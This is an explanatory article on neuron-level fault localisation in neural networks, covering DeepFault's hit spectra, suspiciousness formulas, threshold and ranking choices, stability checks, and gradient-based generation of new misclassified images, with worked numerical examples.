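# Finding the neurons behind a network's misclassifications and generating new failing inputs from them

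## What it means to hold a neuron responsible for an error

Neuron-level fault localisation is a group of techniques for finding which internal units of a trained neural network are associated with its mistakes. An engineer runs the network on many labelled inputs, separates those it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and ranks its units by how closely their activity goes with the wrong answers. In some of these techniques, the engineer then alters correctly classified inputs to excite the top-ranked units and collects the new mistakes that result. The idea comes from software engineering, where researchers have used test results for decades to narrow down which line of a program contains a bug. It is much less clear what it would mean for a unit to be wrong than for a line of code to be wrong, and how engineers can use the rankings depends on that meaning.

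### A small image classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) experimented with several small networks that classify these images in *DeepFault*, and one of them, MNIST_1, is a convenient example. It takes in the 784 pixel values of an image, passes them through five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, and ends in ten output neurons, one for each digit.

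A neuron is one computing unit. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is its activation, which goes on to every neuron in the next layer. In MNIST_1 the function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and multiplies a negative one by 0.01. So a neuron that receives 0.8 and 0.5, with weights 1.0 and −0.4, has the sum 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the activation 0.6. Flip the signs of both weights and the activation drops to −0.006. The whole network has 784 × 30 + 4 × 30 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 27,420 weights, and everything it has learned about digits sits in those numbers. (Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights across the whole image, and there people usually count all the outputs of one such set, a channel, as a single neuron.)

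A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. During training, the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right labels. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a single neuron's activation with respect to its inputs. For the two-input neuron above, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.04, so the gradient is (1.0, −0.4). Raising the first input and lowering the second would therefore excite the neuron.

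The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest value. An image is a passing input if the answer matches its label and a failing input if the network misclassifies it. MNIST_1 classifies 96.6% of the test images correctly, which gives about 9,660 passing inputs and 340 failing ones.

### Finding a faulty line from test results

Suppose a shop gives its members 10% off, and a programmer types 0.8 where the code should have 0.9:

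```
1  price = total
2  if member:
3      price = price * 0.8
4  return price
```

Five tests give these results:

| Test | Total | Member | Correct price | Returned price | Result | Lines executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | no | 100 | 100 | pass | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | 50 | no | 50 | 50 | pass | 1, 2, 4 |
| C | 100 | yes | 90 | 80 | fail | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 20 | yes | 18 | 16 | fail | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
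| E | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | pass | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

A program's spectrum is the record of which parts each test executed. Spectrum-based fault localisation needs only the last two columns. Lines 1, 2 and 4 run in every test, so they don't help distinguish failures from passes. Line 3 runs in both failing tests but in only one of the three passing tests, so it goes to the top of the list, and the programmer reads it first and finds the bug there.

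Software engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) uses the standard definitions from the IEEE glossary. The fault is the incorrect step in the program (the 0.8), the error is the wrong value it produces during a run (a price of 80), and the failure is the wrong result that somebody sees. Test E executes the fault without producing an error, because 80% of zero is zero. Writers on neural networks use the terms more loosely and usually call the misclassification itself an error.

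A high rank does not always mean a bad line, even in software. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fee-calculating program in which one line multiplies by 0.20 instead of 0.10. That line gets the top score, 1.000, but the correct line `if amount > 200` gets the next highest, 0.750, because every run that reaches the faulty line must first go through that test. A programmer can tell the two apart by reading the code. It is unclear whether the ranked lists save much time in practice. De Souza and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tried these methods on small programs with a single known fault, and that software companies rarely use them.

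### From lines to neurons

To apply the method to a network, neurons replace lines of code and labelled images replace tests. A line either runs or does not, but a neuron computes a number for every image, so a neuron is usually counted as active on an image if its activation is above a threshold. Each neuron then has a hit spectrum, made up of four counts (active or inactive, on passing or failing inputs). Formulas borrowed from software debugging turn these counts into a suspiciousness score, which is high for a neuron that is often active on failing inputs and seldom on passing ones. The k neurons with the highest scores are the suspicious neurons.

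DeepFault was the first work to combine this kind of localisation with generating new inputs. It runs a trained network on a test set, records the hit spectrum of every neuron in the hidden layers, scores the neurons, and selects the k most suspicious. It then takes correctly classified images and shifts their pixels, within a set limit, along the average gradient of the selected neurons' activations. This tends to raise those activations and often makes the network misclassify the image.

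Eniser and colleagues claim to be the first to use fault localisation to identify suspicious neurons and then guide the creation of new inputs. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes an earlier method, MODE, by Ma and colleagues, which identifies the internal features most responsible for a network's misbehaviour and uses them to choose or make inputs for retraining. DeepFault added the hit spectrum and the debugging formulas.

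Those formulas can rank things other than neurons. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, applied them to the pixels of one image. Their tool makes many copies of the image and masks random pixels in each. A copy "passes" if the network still gives it the original label and "fails" if the label changes, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is "slightly abusing" the notions of passing and failing tests. The tool ranks the pixels with the usual formulas, then adds them back in order of rank until the network returns the original label. For most images, about 10% of the pixels are enough. The original label can be right or wrong, since the purpose is to explain an answer, not to find a mistake.

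Kanwal and colleagues ranked regions of space. They divided the workspace of a simulated robot arm into small cubes and recorded which cubes the arm passed through in 96,000 attempts to pick something up, made by four robot-control models. On held-out attempts, the best formulas told failures from successes with an average ROC-AUC of 0.704, which is roughly the chance that a random failed attempt scores higher than a random successful one (a coin toss would give 0.5). A high score for a cube means that the arm tends to be there when attempts fail. The scores help predict failures even though the cubes themselves are not defective.

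### Where the analogy strains

In the discount program, tests A and B skip line 3, and that difference reveals the fault. Networks don't skip neurons in this way. All 150 hidden neurons of MNIST_1 compute a value for every image, and the output combines all their contributions. Eniser and colleagues accept that identifying a single defective neuron would therefore have limited value, so DeepFault selects a set. They also exclude the input neurons, which only hold pixel values, and the output neurons, which in their view only aggregate the last hidden layer's outputs.

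The more serious difference is where the mistakes come from. Somebody typed 0.8, but nobody typed the 27,420 weights in MNIST_1 or expected the network to be perfect. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since people introduce faults into code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its makers anticipate it. They leave the question open and use "fault" for convenience. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) make the same point about testing in *DeepLocalize*. A wrong output shows that an ordinary program has a bug, but a wrong classification need not, because no network can guarantee 100% accuracy. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug, and a model with no errors usually raises the suspicion that it has memorised its training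 data. The 340 failures of MNIST_1 may simply be what a network of that size does with some untidy handwriting.

It follows that a method for localising errors to neurons can't be scored against a known answer, because nobody knows the right weights for a neuron. In an ordinary program, a programmer who opens line 3 can see that 0.8 should be 0.9, and a researcher can score a localisation method by how high it ranks that line. Sohn and colleagues faced this problem when testing their own method, which localises and then repairs individual weights. Because they had no catalogue of known causes, they cut training short to get networks with plenty of errors, keeping accuracy under 90%, and separately used the errors that remain after full training. In both cases they could check whether a repair worked, but not whether they had found "the" faulty weight.

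### Faults in the program that trains the network

People do commit faults in the ordinary sense when they write the program that builds and trains a network. Wardat and colleagues give an example from Stack Overflow, where a developer asked why a classifier would not learn. The code used mean squared error as its loss function when the task called for categorical cross-entropy, and the first two layers had no activation functions. The DeepLocalize tool finds such mistakes by recording weights, gradients, losses and layer outputs during training, and it reports the layer and the stage of the computation where the values go wrong. It flagged 34 of 40 faulty programs and located the fault in 21.

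*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents deepmufl, a tool that, like DeepFault, starts from a finished network and a set of passing and failing inputs. It makes altered copies of the network, for instance by halving a neuron's weights or swapping a layer's activation function, and records which inputs each alteration affects. A layer ranks high if altering it affects mainly the failing inputs. Unlike DeepFault, deepmufl is looking for a developer's bad decision, such as a wrong activation function or a missing layer. It ranked the faulty layer first in 53 of 109 faulty models from Stack Overflow.

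Tools of this type can be tested against known faults, though these are a poor standard. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four such tools and found that the best named an average of only 31% of the known faults. The best result rose to 61% when the study also accepted other changes that improved the network at least as much as the known fix, because one broken training program can have several equally good fixes in different places. It is also doubtful that the known faults are realistic. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) checked 305 supposedly real faults from five collections and found that 15.4% met its conditions for realism.

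A neuron ranking serves a different purpose from these tools. It would still list suspicious neurons in the Stack Overflow classifier, but the list would not point the developer to the loss function.

### Three claims about a suspicious neuron

"This neuron is responsible for the error" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

The weakest claim is one of correlation, that the neuron is active more often on failing inputs than on passing ones. The hit spectrum shows this directly, at least for the images tested. But the samples can be small, because DeepFault analyses each class separately. If there are 340 failures across ten digits, each digit has about 34 on average, which is little data for ranking 150 neurons.

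A neuron's activity can also correlate with errors without causing them. For example, a neuron might respond to a nearly closed loop at the top of a digit. Untidy 4s and untidy 9s both activate it, and a network is likely to confuse those images. The neuron would get a high score because it is active on hard images, like the correct line that comes before the faulty one in the fee program. Switching it off might well make the confusion worse.

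The intervention claim is that changing only the neuron's activation changes the errors. Damping the neuron might turn failing inputs into passing ones, or exciting it might turn passing inputs into failing ones. The first would be much better evidence of blame. Exciting almost any neuron strongly enough may cause errors, so the second result means little without a comparison with other neurons excited equally strongly. Changing an image's pixels is also an imprecise way to intervene on one neuron, since every neuron in the network depends on those pixels.

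The training claim, which goes furthest, is that the neuron's weights are badly trained, meaning that better values would reduce the network's errors without causing new ones elsewhere. The intervention claim can be true of a neuron when the training claim is false, for example when the image is illegible or its label is wrong. The reverse can also happen. A neuron with bad weights may fail to respond to a pen stroke that it should detect, and its inactivity on the failing images then lowers its score. The same problem arises in software when a programmer causes a fault by leaving out code, because tests can't execute the missing lines.

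DeepFault moves rather quickly from the correlation claim to the training claim. Eniser and colleagues describe the suspicious neurons as ones whose weights "have not been calibrated correctly", and cite as support that images altered to excite these neurons are often misclassified. That evidence bears on the intervention claim, but only for exciting neurons, and only indirectly, since the experiment changes pixels and leaves the weights alone. Supporting the training claim would require retraining or replacing the suspicious neurons' weights, doing the same for a similar set of unsuspicious neurons, and counting the errors on passing and failing inputs before and after.

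## Counting activations and ranking neurons

To rank the neurons of a trained network, an engineer first runs a labelled test set and fills in each neuron's hit spectrum, whose four counts have these short names:

| | Failing inputs | Passing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | `af` | `ap` |
| Neuron not active | `nf` | `np` |

The four counts add up to the size of the test set, which is a handy check on the code. The total number of failing inputs, F = `af` + `nf`, is the same for every neuron, and so is the number of passing inputs, P = `ap` + `np`. In pseudocode, the counting looks like this:

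```
for image, label in test_set:
    active = activations(image) > threshold
    if network(image) == label:
        ap += active
        np += not active
    else:
        af += active
        nf += not active
```

Here `active` holds one true-or-false value per neuron, so each addition updates every neuron's count at once. Rashedi and Schupp rewrote DeepFault's counting in this form in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025). Their version took 0.26 seconds for 1,280 images on a network with eight layers of 20 neurons, compared with 3.72 seconds for DeepFault's own code. Part of the difference is that their version counts only one layer, while DeepFault's code goes through all of them.

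The scoring and ranking then follow mechanically, but the list depends heavily on choices that come before the formula, starting with what "active" means.

### Choosing the activation threshold

Eniser and colleagues call a neuron active when its activation is above a "predefined threshold", but they don't give the value. Zero is the natural choice for their networks, because a leaky ReLU neuron has a positive activation exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) extends DeepFault from single neurons to chains of neurons. It uses a threshold of zero with plain ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. Rashedi and Schupp also use zero. They found that it spread the scores reasonably well, and they expect a higher threshold to help only when most neurons are active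 on most inputs.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer a threshold of zero. Suppose someone multiplies all the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The neuron's activation is now ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same numbers, so the network gives the same answers. This rescaling could completely change the neuron's hit spectrum if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is zero, because multiplying a sum by 10 does not change its sign.

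Plain ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if the code tests for "at least zero" instead of "above zero", every neuron is active on every image and all the scores are equal. Hashemifar and colleagues write in their text that the output must exceed 0.0, but their printed algorithm uses ≥, so a reader who copied it with a threshold of zero would get a useless ranking. A threshold of zero also fails for sigmoid neurons, because their outputs always lie between 0 and 1. The equivalent threshold for a sigmoid neuron is 0.5, its output when its summed input is zero.

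*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) counts a whole channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. A filter that slides over a 32-by-32 image can produce 1,024 activations, so an engineer who counts neurons this way has to reduce them to one number before applying the threshold. The obvious choices are the mean and the maximum. With ReLU and a threshold of zero, they give the same result, since both are positive whenever any position is, and channels look active nearly all the time. If a channel responded at one position in a hundred, and the positions were independent, it would count as active on 99.997% of images. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold of zero is still much less informative for a channel than for a single neuron. A better threshold might be the channel's own median over the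 test set, which makes every channel active on about half the images.

### Choosing which inputs to compare

DeepFault counts activations separately for each class. For the digit 9, the passing inputs are the 9s that the network classifies correctly, and the failing inputs are the 9s that it misclassifies. The ranking of neurons for 9 may therefore differ from the ranking for 4. Eniser and colleagues separate the classes because images of one class tend to activate similar neurons.

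Pooling the classes could produce badly misleading scores. Suppose a network misclassifies 9s more often than other digits, so that 9s make up 25% of the failing images but only 10% of the passing ones. A neuron that is active on every 9 and on nothing else would then be active 2.5 times as often on failing images as on passing ones, and the pooled counts would make it look suspicious. But among the 9s alone, the neuron is active on every image, so its activity doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its pooled score reflects only the network's higher error rate on 9s.

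The shortage of failing inputs in each class gets worse as networks improve. One small convolutional network in Rashedi and Schupp's experiments classifies 98.63% of the MNIST test images correctly, which leaves 137 failures, or about 14 per digit. Suppose that none of a network's 150 neurons is related to its errors, and that each is active on half of all images, independently of the others. By chance alone, about one of the 150 would be active on 12 or more of the 14 failing images, and a ranking would put it near the top.

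Dividing the failures more finely makes the samples even smaller. Rashedi and Schupp describe Duran and colleagues' (2021) variant of DeepFault, which analyses failures by pairs of classes, such as 4s mistaken for 9s. Ten digits make 90 such pairs, so the roughly 340 failures of MNIST_1 would average fewer than four per pair. Some pairs of digits are confused much more often than others, so a few might have enough failures to analyse and most would have almost none.

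Rashedi and Schupp count by class for a different purpose: to alter images of other classes so that the network assigns them to a chosen class t. Their algorithm treats images of class t that the network misclassifies as failing. They expect the top-ranked neurons to lead towards t, but offer only an intuition for this. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because these neurons are the ones active when the network fails to recognise t.

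### Choosing which neurons to score

DeepFault scores only hidden neurons. A good reason to leave out the output neurons is that scoring them would be circular. If the network takes many 4s for 9s, the output neuron for 9 will be high on the failing 4s, because that high value is what makes the answer 9. The neuron would get a high score, but the engineer would learn nothing new from it. Eniser and colleagues justify the choice partly by the output neurons' limited influence on the decision, which is a weaker reason and an odd one, since those neurons decide the answer.

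Some methods restrict the candidates further. Rashedi and Schupp pick one hidden layer by hand and score only its neurons, which saves time but excludes neurons in the other layers. Hashemifar and colleagues rank each layer separately and take the top k from each. With k = 10, their method selects 50 suspicious neurons in MNIST_1, a third of the network, while DeepFault selects ten.

### Four formulas

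DeepFault uses three formulas from software debugging, called Tarantula, Ochiai and D*. Hashemifar and colleagues keep Tarantula and Ochiai and add Barinel.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (`af`/F) / (`af`/F + `ap`/P) |
| Ochiai | `af` / √(F × (`af` + `ap`)) |
| D* | `af`³ / (`ap` + `nf`) |
| Barinel | 1 − `ap` / (`af` + `ap`) |

Barinel is the easiest to interpret. It equals `af` / (`af` + `ap`), the share of inputs activating the neuron that are failing ones. Tarantula is similar, but it first divides `af` by the total number of failing inputs and `ap` by the total number of passing inputs. A neuron that is active for the same proportion of failing and passing inputs therefore scores 0.5, however rare failures are.

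Ochiai also accounts for how many of the failures the neuron covers. The square of its score is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fail, multiplied by the share of all failing inputs on which the neuron is active. Both shares must be fairly large for the neuron to score high. The formula comes from a 1957 study of the distribution of sole fish around Japan and was later used in debugging. de Souza and colleagues mention experiments on ordinary programs in which Ochiai located faults better than Tarantula.

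The asterisk in D* stands for an exponent that the user chooses. Eniser and colleagues use 3, a common value in software debugging. The numerator is the number of failing inputs on which the neuron is active, raised to that exponent. The denominator is the number of passing inputs on which the neuron is active plus the number of failing inputs on which it is inactive.

Take a test set with 10 failing and 90 passing inputs, and three neurons. Neuron A is active on 8 of the failing inputs and 36 of the passing ones, neuron B on 3 and 3, and neuron C on all 100. For A, the Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, the Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 44) = 0.381, the D* score is 512 / (36 + 2) = 13.5, and the Barinel score is 8 / 44 = 0.18. The same steps for B and C give:

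| Neuron | `af` | `ap` | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 36 | 0.67 | 0.381 | 13.5 | 0.18 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.387 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.316 | 11.1 | 0.10 |

Tarantula scores B far above A. B is active on few inputs, but half of them fail, compared with a tenth of the whole test set. Ochiai scores the two almost equally, since A is active on most of the failing inputs and B on only three. D* ranks A first and C second, although C is active on every input and so can't distinguish failing inputs from passing ones.

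A neuron that is active on a single failing input and on no passing inputs gets the maximum score of 1.00 from both Tarantula and Barinel, which puts it ahead of A, B and C. Its Ochiai score is only 0.316, the same as C's. A neuron that is never active produces 0/0 in every formula except D*, so the code has to assign it a score, normally zero. D* is undefined for a neuron that is active on all the failing inputs and none of the passing ones, because the denominator is zero. The code should rank that neuron first.

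Ties are common. *Method Calls Frequency-Based Tie-Breaking Strategy For Software Fault Localization* (2021) describes an ordinary program in which Tarantula, Ochiai and D* each give several methods the same score. With 14 failing images per class, many neurons are likely to have equal counts too. Kanwal and colleagues let parts with equal scores share a rank, but DeepFault must select exactly k neurons, so it breaks ties by choosing neurons in deeper layers.

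A formula that is close to optimal for one kind of program can be a poor choice for a network. *A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) assumes that a program contains exactly one fault, runs the same way every time, and fails at least one test. From these assumptions it derives a formula that differs in form from an older one, Naish01, but produces the same ranking. Under those assumptions a test can fail only if it executes the fault, so any line that some failing test skips cannot be faulty. Applying that rule to the three neurons above would eliminate A and B and leave only C.

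### Why Tarantula and Barinel always agree

Tarantula and Barinel rank the three neurons in the same order, and they will do so for any set of neurons scored on the same inputs. To see why, let r = `ap`/`af`, the number of passing activations per failing activation. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by `af` gives:

```
Barinel   = 1 / (1 + r)
Tarantula = 1 / (1 + (F/P) × r)
```

F and P are the same for every neuron, so F/P is a fixed positive number. Both scores therefore depend only on the neuron's r, and both fall as r rises. A neuron with `af` = 0 that is active on some passing inputs has no defined r, but both formulas give it zero, below every neuron with `af` above zero. So the two rankings are identical, including ties. In the example, r is 1 for B, 4.5 for A and 9 for C, so both formulas rank B first, then A, then C.

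Experiments by Hashemifar and colleagues confirm this. The researchers reran DeepFault on six networks with three values of k each, and Tarantula and Barinel led to exactly the same accuracy and loss in all 18 settings. They call the two formulas' performance "comparable" but do not mention the reason. Running both formulas on the same counts is redundant, and their agreement does not confirm the ranking.

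The proof requires F and P to be the same for every neuron in the ranking. It doesn't hold if each neuron's counts include only the inputs for which that neuron is relevant to the answer, as in the chain method of Hashemifar and colleagues. It also doesn't hold if one list combines the rankings for several classes, because F/P is larger for a class with many failures. Tarantula, unlike Barinel, adjusts for this difference.

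### D* and neurons that are always active

D* gave poor results on the larger networks in the DeepFault experiments, and neuron C suggests a possible reason. Suppose a neuron is active on a share f of the failing inputs and a share p of the passing ones. Its D* score is F³f³ / (Pp + F(1 − f)), and an always-active neuron scores F³/P. So the neuron outranks the always-active one only if

```
f³ > p + (F/P) × (1 − f)
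```

This condition is hard to meet, and gets harder as failures become more common relative to passes. In the example, F/P is 10/90, and a neuron active on four of the ten failing inputs and no passing inputs scores 64/6 = 10.7, just below C.

The larger networks also fail far more often. Eniser and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and they classify only 70% to 76% of the test images correctly, compared with 95% to 96.6% for the MNIST networks. At MNIST_1's overall failure rate, F/P is about 0.035, and a neuron that is never active on a passing image needs to be active on about 29% of the failing ones to outrank an always-active neuron. For the least accurate CIFAR-10 network, F/P is about 0.43, and the neuron needs to be active on about 57% of the failing images. A neuron active on 70% of failing images and 30% of passing ones would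 outrank an always-active neuron in MNIST_1, but not in that CIFAR-10 network.

The D* lists for the CIFAR-10 networks may therefore be filled with neurons that are active on nearly every image. This explanation is untested, and it depends on how many such neurons those networks have. The neurons ranked highest by D* also tended to be in different layers than those ranked highest by Tarantula, which may matter more. A simple test would be to remove every neuron active on more than, say, 95% of the images, rank the rest again with D*, and see whether the results improve.

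### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

A threshold discards the size of an activation. A neuron with an activation of about 0.1 on every passing image and about 5 on every failing one separates the two groups perfectly, but with a threshold of zero it is always active and gets the same scores as C. Averaging activations can recover some of this information. *FairFLRep* (2025), a method for finding and repairing weights that make a classifier unfair, multiplies each weight by the average activation of the neuron that feeds it, so a strongly active neuron counts for more than a weakly active one.

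Even the size of an activation does not show how much a neuron affects the rest of the network, because the effect also depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a continuous score that includes these weights. They used it to look for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, in six large language models. In part of each layer, every neuron multiplies its activation by a list of outgoing weights and adds the resulting vector to the layer's output. The neuron's score is the length of that vector divided by the length of the layer's whole output. Suppose the whole output has length 10. A neuron with activation 4 and outgoing weights of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.04, so its score is 0.004. A neuron with activation 0.5 and outgoing weights of length 2 adds a vector of length 1, so its score is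 0.1. A hit spectrum counts both neurons as active, but the one with the smaller activation contributes 25 times as much.

Gao and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept only the questions that it got right every time or wrong every time, which gave 1,000 of each. Another language model marked the tokens that contained the answer, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is". For each response, they then averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

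A logistic regression replaces the debugging formula. This simple classifier gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted scores to estimate the probability of a hallucination. Only the answer tokens of false responses count as positive training examples. Answer tokens of true responses and all non-answer tokens count as negative, so that the classifier does not pick out neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. The training objective also includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the ones associated with hallucination.

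These neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total in every model. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, a model with about seven billion weights, a classifier that used only these neurons was right on 78.4% of held-out trivia answers, against 61.7% for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This comparison matters because even the classifier using random neurons did well above a coin toss. But on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right 43.1% of the time with the selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones.

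The logistic regression assesses all the neurons together, whereas a hit spectrum assesses each one separately. If two neurons carry the same information, a debugging formula gives both a high score, so the list of suspicious neurons contains a near-duplicate. The penalised regression tends to keep only one of them. This shortens the list, but which neuron remains may depend on chance.

### How many neurons to keep

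Eniser and colleagues tried k = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on the MNIST networks and 10 to 50 on the CIFAR-10 networks, but gave no rule for choosing k. Changing k made little difference to the errors they could produce, probably in part because neurons near the top of a ranking often respond to the same changes in an image. When they altered MNIST images to excite only the most suspicious neuron, the activations of the top ten rose in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the formula.

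Rashedi and Schupp compared k = 10 with k = 50 on six combinations of network and dataset, altering images so that the network would assign them to class 0. The larger k hardly changed the success rate in four of the six. It raised the rate greatly in the other two, which both used a small convolutional network, including from 0.64% to 24.13% on handwritten digits. The larger k took up to about three and a half times as long. The best value evidently depends on the network, so an engineer has to try several.

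Gao and colleagues choose the number of neurons more systematically. They try a range of values for the penalty λ, which determines how many neurons keep a non-zero weight. They then pick the value that maximises the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out responses and the language model's accuracy on trivia questions with the selected neurons switched off. The classifier misses part of the signal if too few neurons are selected, but selecting too many includes neurons that the language model needs for ordinary language, so switching them off lowers its accuracy. The same method would work for DeepFault. An engineer could raise k until switching off the suspicious neurons starts to damage correct classifications.

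### Checking whether a ranking is stable

In the worked example, Ochiai ranks B above A, with scores of 0.387 and 0.381. If B had been active on one more of the 90 passing inputs, its score would have been 3 / √(10 × 7) = 0.359 and A would have come first. An engineer who sees only the finished list can't tell that one image decided the order.

Bootstrap resampling shows how much a ranking depends on such accidents. The engineer draws 10 inputs at random from the 10 failing ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some may appear twice and others not at all. The engineer does the same with the 90 passing inputs, recomputes every score and notes the new top k. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often each neuron is in the top k. Neuron B is active on only three failing inputs, and in about 3% of the resamples none of the three appears, so its score drops to zero. The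 procedure takes little compute because the program reuses a stored record of which neurons were active on which inputs instead of running the network again.

To compare two lists of neurons, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no neurons in common. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used the index to test Gao and colleagues' method on Gemma 3 4B, a language model with 348,160 candidate neurons. They repeated the selection on five resamples for each of three sets of questions. The average index between resamples was 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions that people had typed into a search engine, all below the 0.7 they suggest as the minimum for a stable result. For two lists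 of ten neurons, an index of 0.47 means that about six neurons are on both.

Correlated neurons explain much of the instability. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. When they refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of choosing among them, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked near the top. The lists still predicted false answers well on two of the three sets, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a method has found the only neurons involved, or that it would find the same ones again.

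These figures do not carry over directly to DeepFault. Five resamples are few, and the instability comes partly from the L1 penalty, which hit-spectrum formulas don't have. But a top-k list can be unstable too, because when several correlated neurons have nearly equal scores around position k, a few images determine which of them are included. DeepFault also works with far fewer failing inputs per class than the 1,000 that Gao and colleagues collected. Eniser and colleagues repeated their random baseline five times but ranked the neurons on a single test set, so it is unknown how much their lists would change on another.

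## Turning the ranking into new failing inputs

In the second half of DeepFault, the program alters correctly classified images to excite the suspicious neurons, and the experimenters count how many of the altered images the network misclassifies. Eniser and colleagues expect errors because the excited neurons should send "degenerate information" through the rest of the network. Altering an image can move it across one of the network's decision boundaries, and the network then misclassifies it. The boundaries depend on the weights, which stay fixed, so Eniser and colleagues aren't quite right to say that exciting the neurons shifts the boundaries.

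### The synthesis algorithm

For one passing image, the procedure comes down to four lines:

```
g         = average of gradient(neuron, image) over the k suspicious neurons
change    = clip(step * g, -d, d)
new_image = clip(image + change, lowest, highest)
failed    = network(new_image) != label
```

The first line computes how fast each suspicious neuron's activation changes with every pixel. An MNIST image gives 784 numbers per neuron, and the program averages them pixel by pixel across the k neurons. The second line multiplies the average by a step size and cuts off anything beyond the perturbation limit d. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so it bounds the L-infinity distance between the two images, the largest change in any single pixel. The third line keeps every pixel within the valid range, so a pixel at 0.95 can rise only to 1.0. The last line classifies the new image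 and compares the result with the old label, which assumes that such a small change leaves a 9 looking like a 9.

Eniser and colleagues don't define the function that combines the step with the limit, but the natural reading of their algorithm is that it multiplies first and clips afterwards. After some trial runs, they chose a step of 1 for the MNIST networks and 10 for the CIFAR-10 networks. They set d to 10% of the pixel range, which is 0.1 for MNIST and 25.5 for CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

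If the CIFAR-10 networks received raw pixel values, a step of 10 probably changed their images much less than a step of 1 changed the MNIST images, because the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the pixels. When a network receives values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same function has gradients 255 times smaller, while the same visible change to a pixel is 255 times larger. The step would therefore have to be 255 × 255 = 65,025 times larger to have the same effect.

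### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

```
n1 = ReLU(2*x1 - x2)
n2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

score of class A = 1.0
score of class B = 0.5*n1 + 0.6*n2
```

Suppose n1 and n2 are the two suspicious neurons. The input (0.5, 0.5), whose correct class is A, gives n1 = 0.5 and n2 = 1.0. B scores 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 and A scores 1.0, so A wins and the input passes.

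The gradient of n1 is (2, −1) and the gradient of n2 is (1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0). The second value is 0 because raising x2 lowers n1 by as much as it raises n2. With a step of 1, the proposed change is (1.5, 0), and a limit of 0.1 cuts it to (0.1, 0). The new input is (0.6, 0.5), which is within the valid range.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| n1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
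| n2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Score of A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of B | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Answer | A | B |

Both neurons are more active, B overtakes A, and the passing input has become a failing one.

The label flips here because both neurons feed class B with positive weights, but the algorithm doesn't check for that. It computes gradients of the neurons' activations, which don't depend on the neurons' outgoing weights. If the weight from n1 to B were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the gradients and the new input would be the same, but B's score would fall from 0.35 to 0.31, widening the correct class's lead. DeepFault relies on the ranking to supply neurons whose excitation leads to errors, and a ranking based on correlation can't guarantee that.

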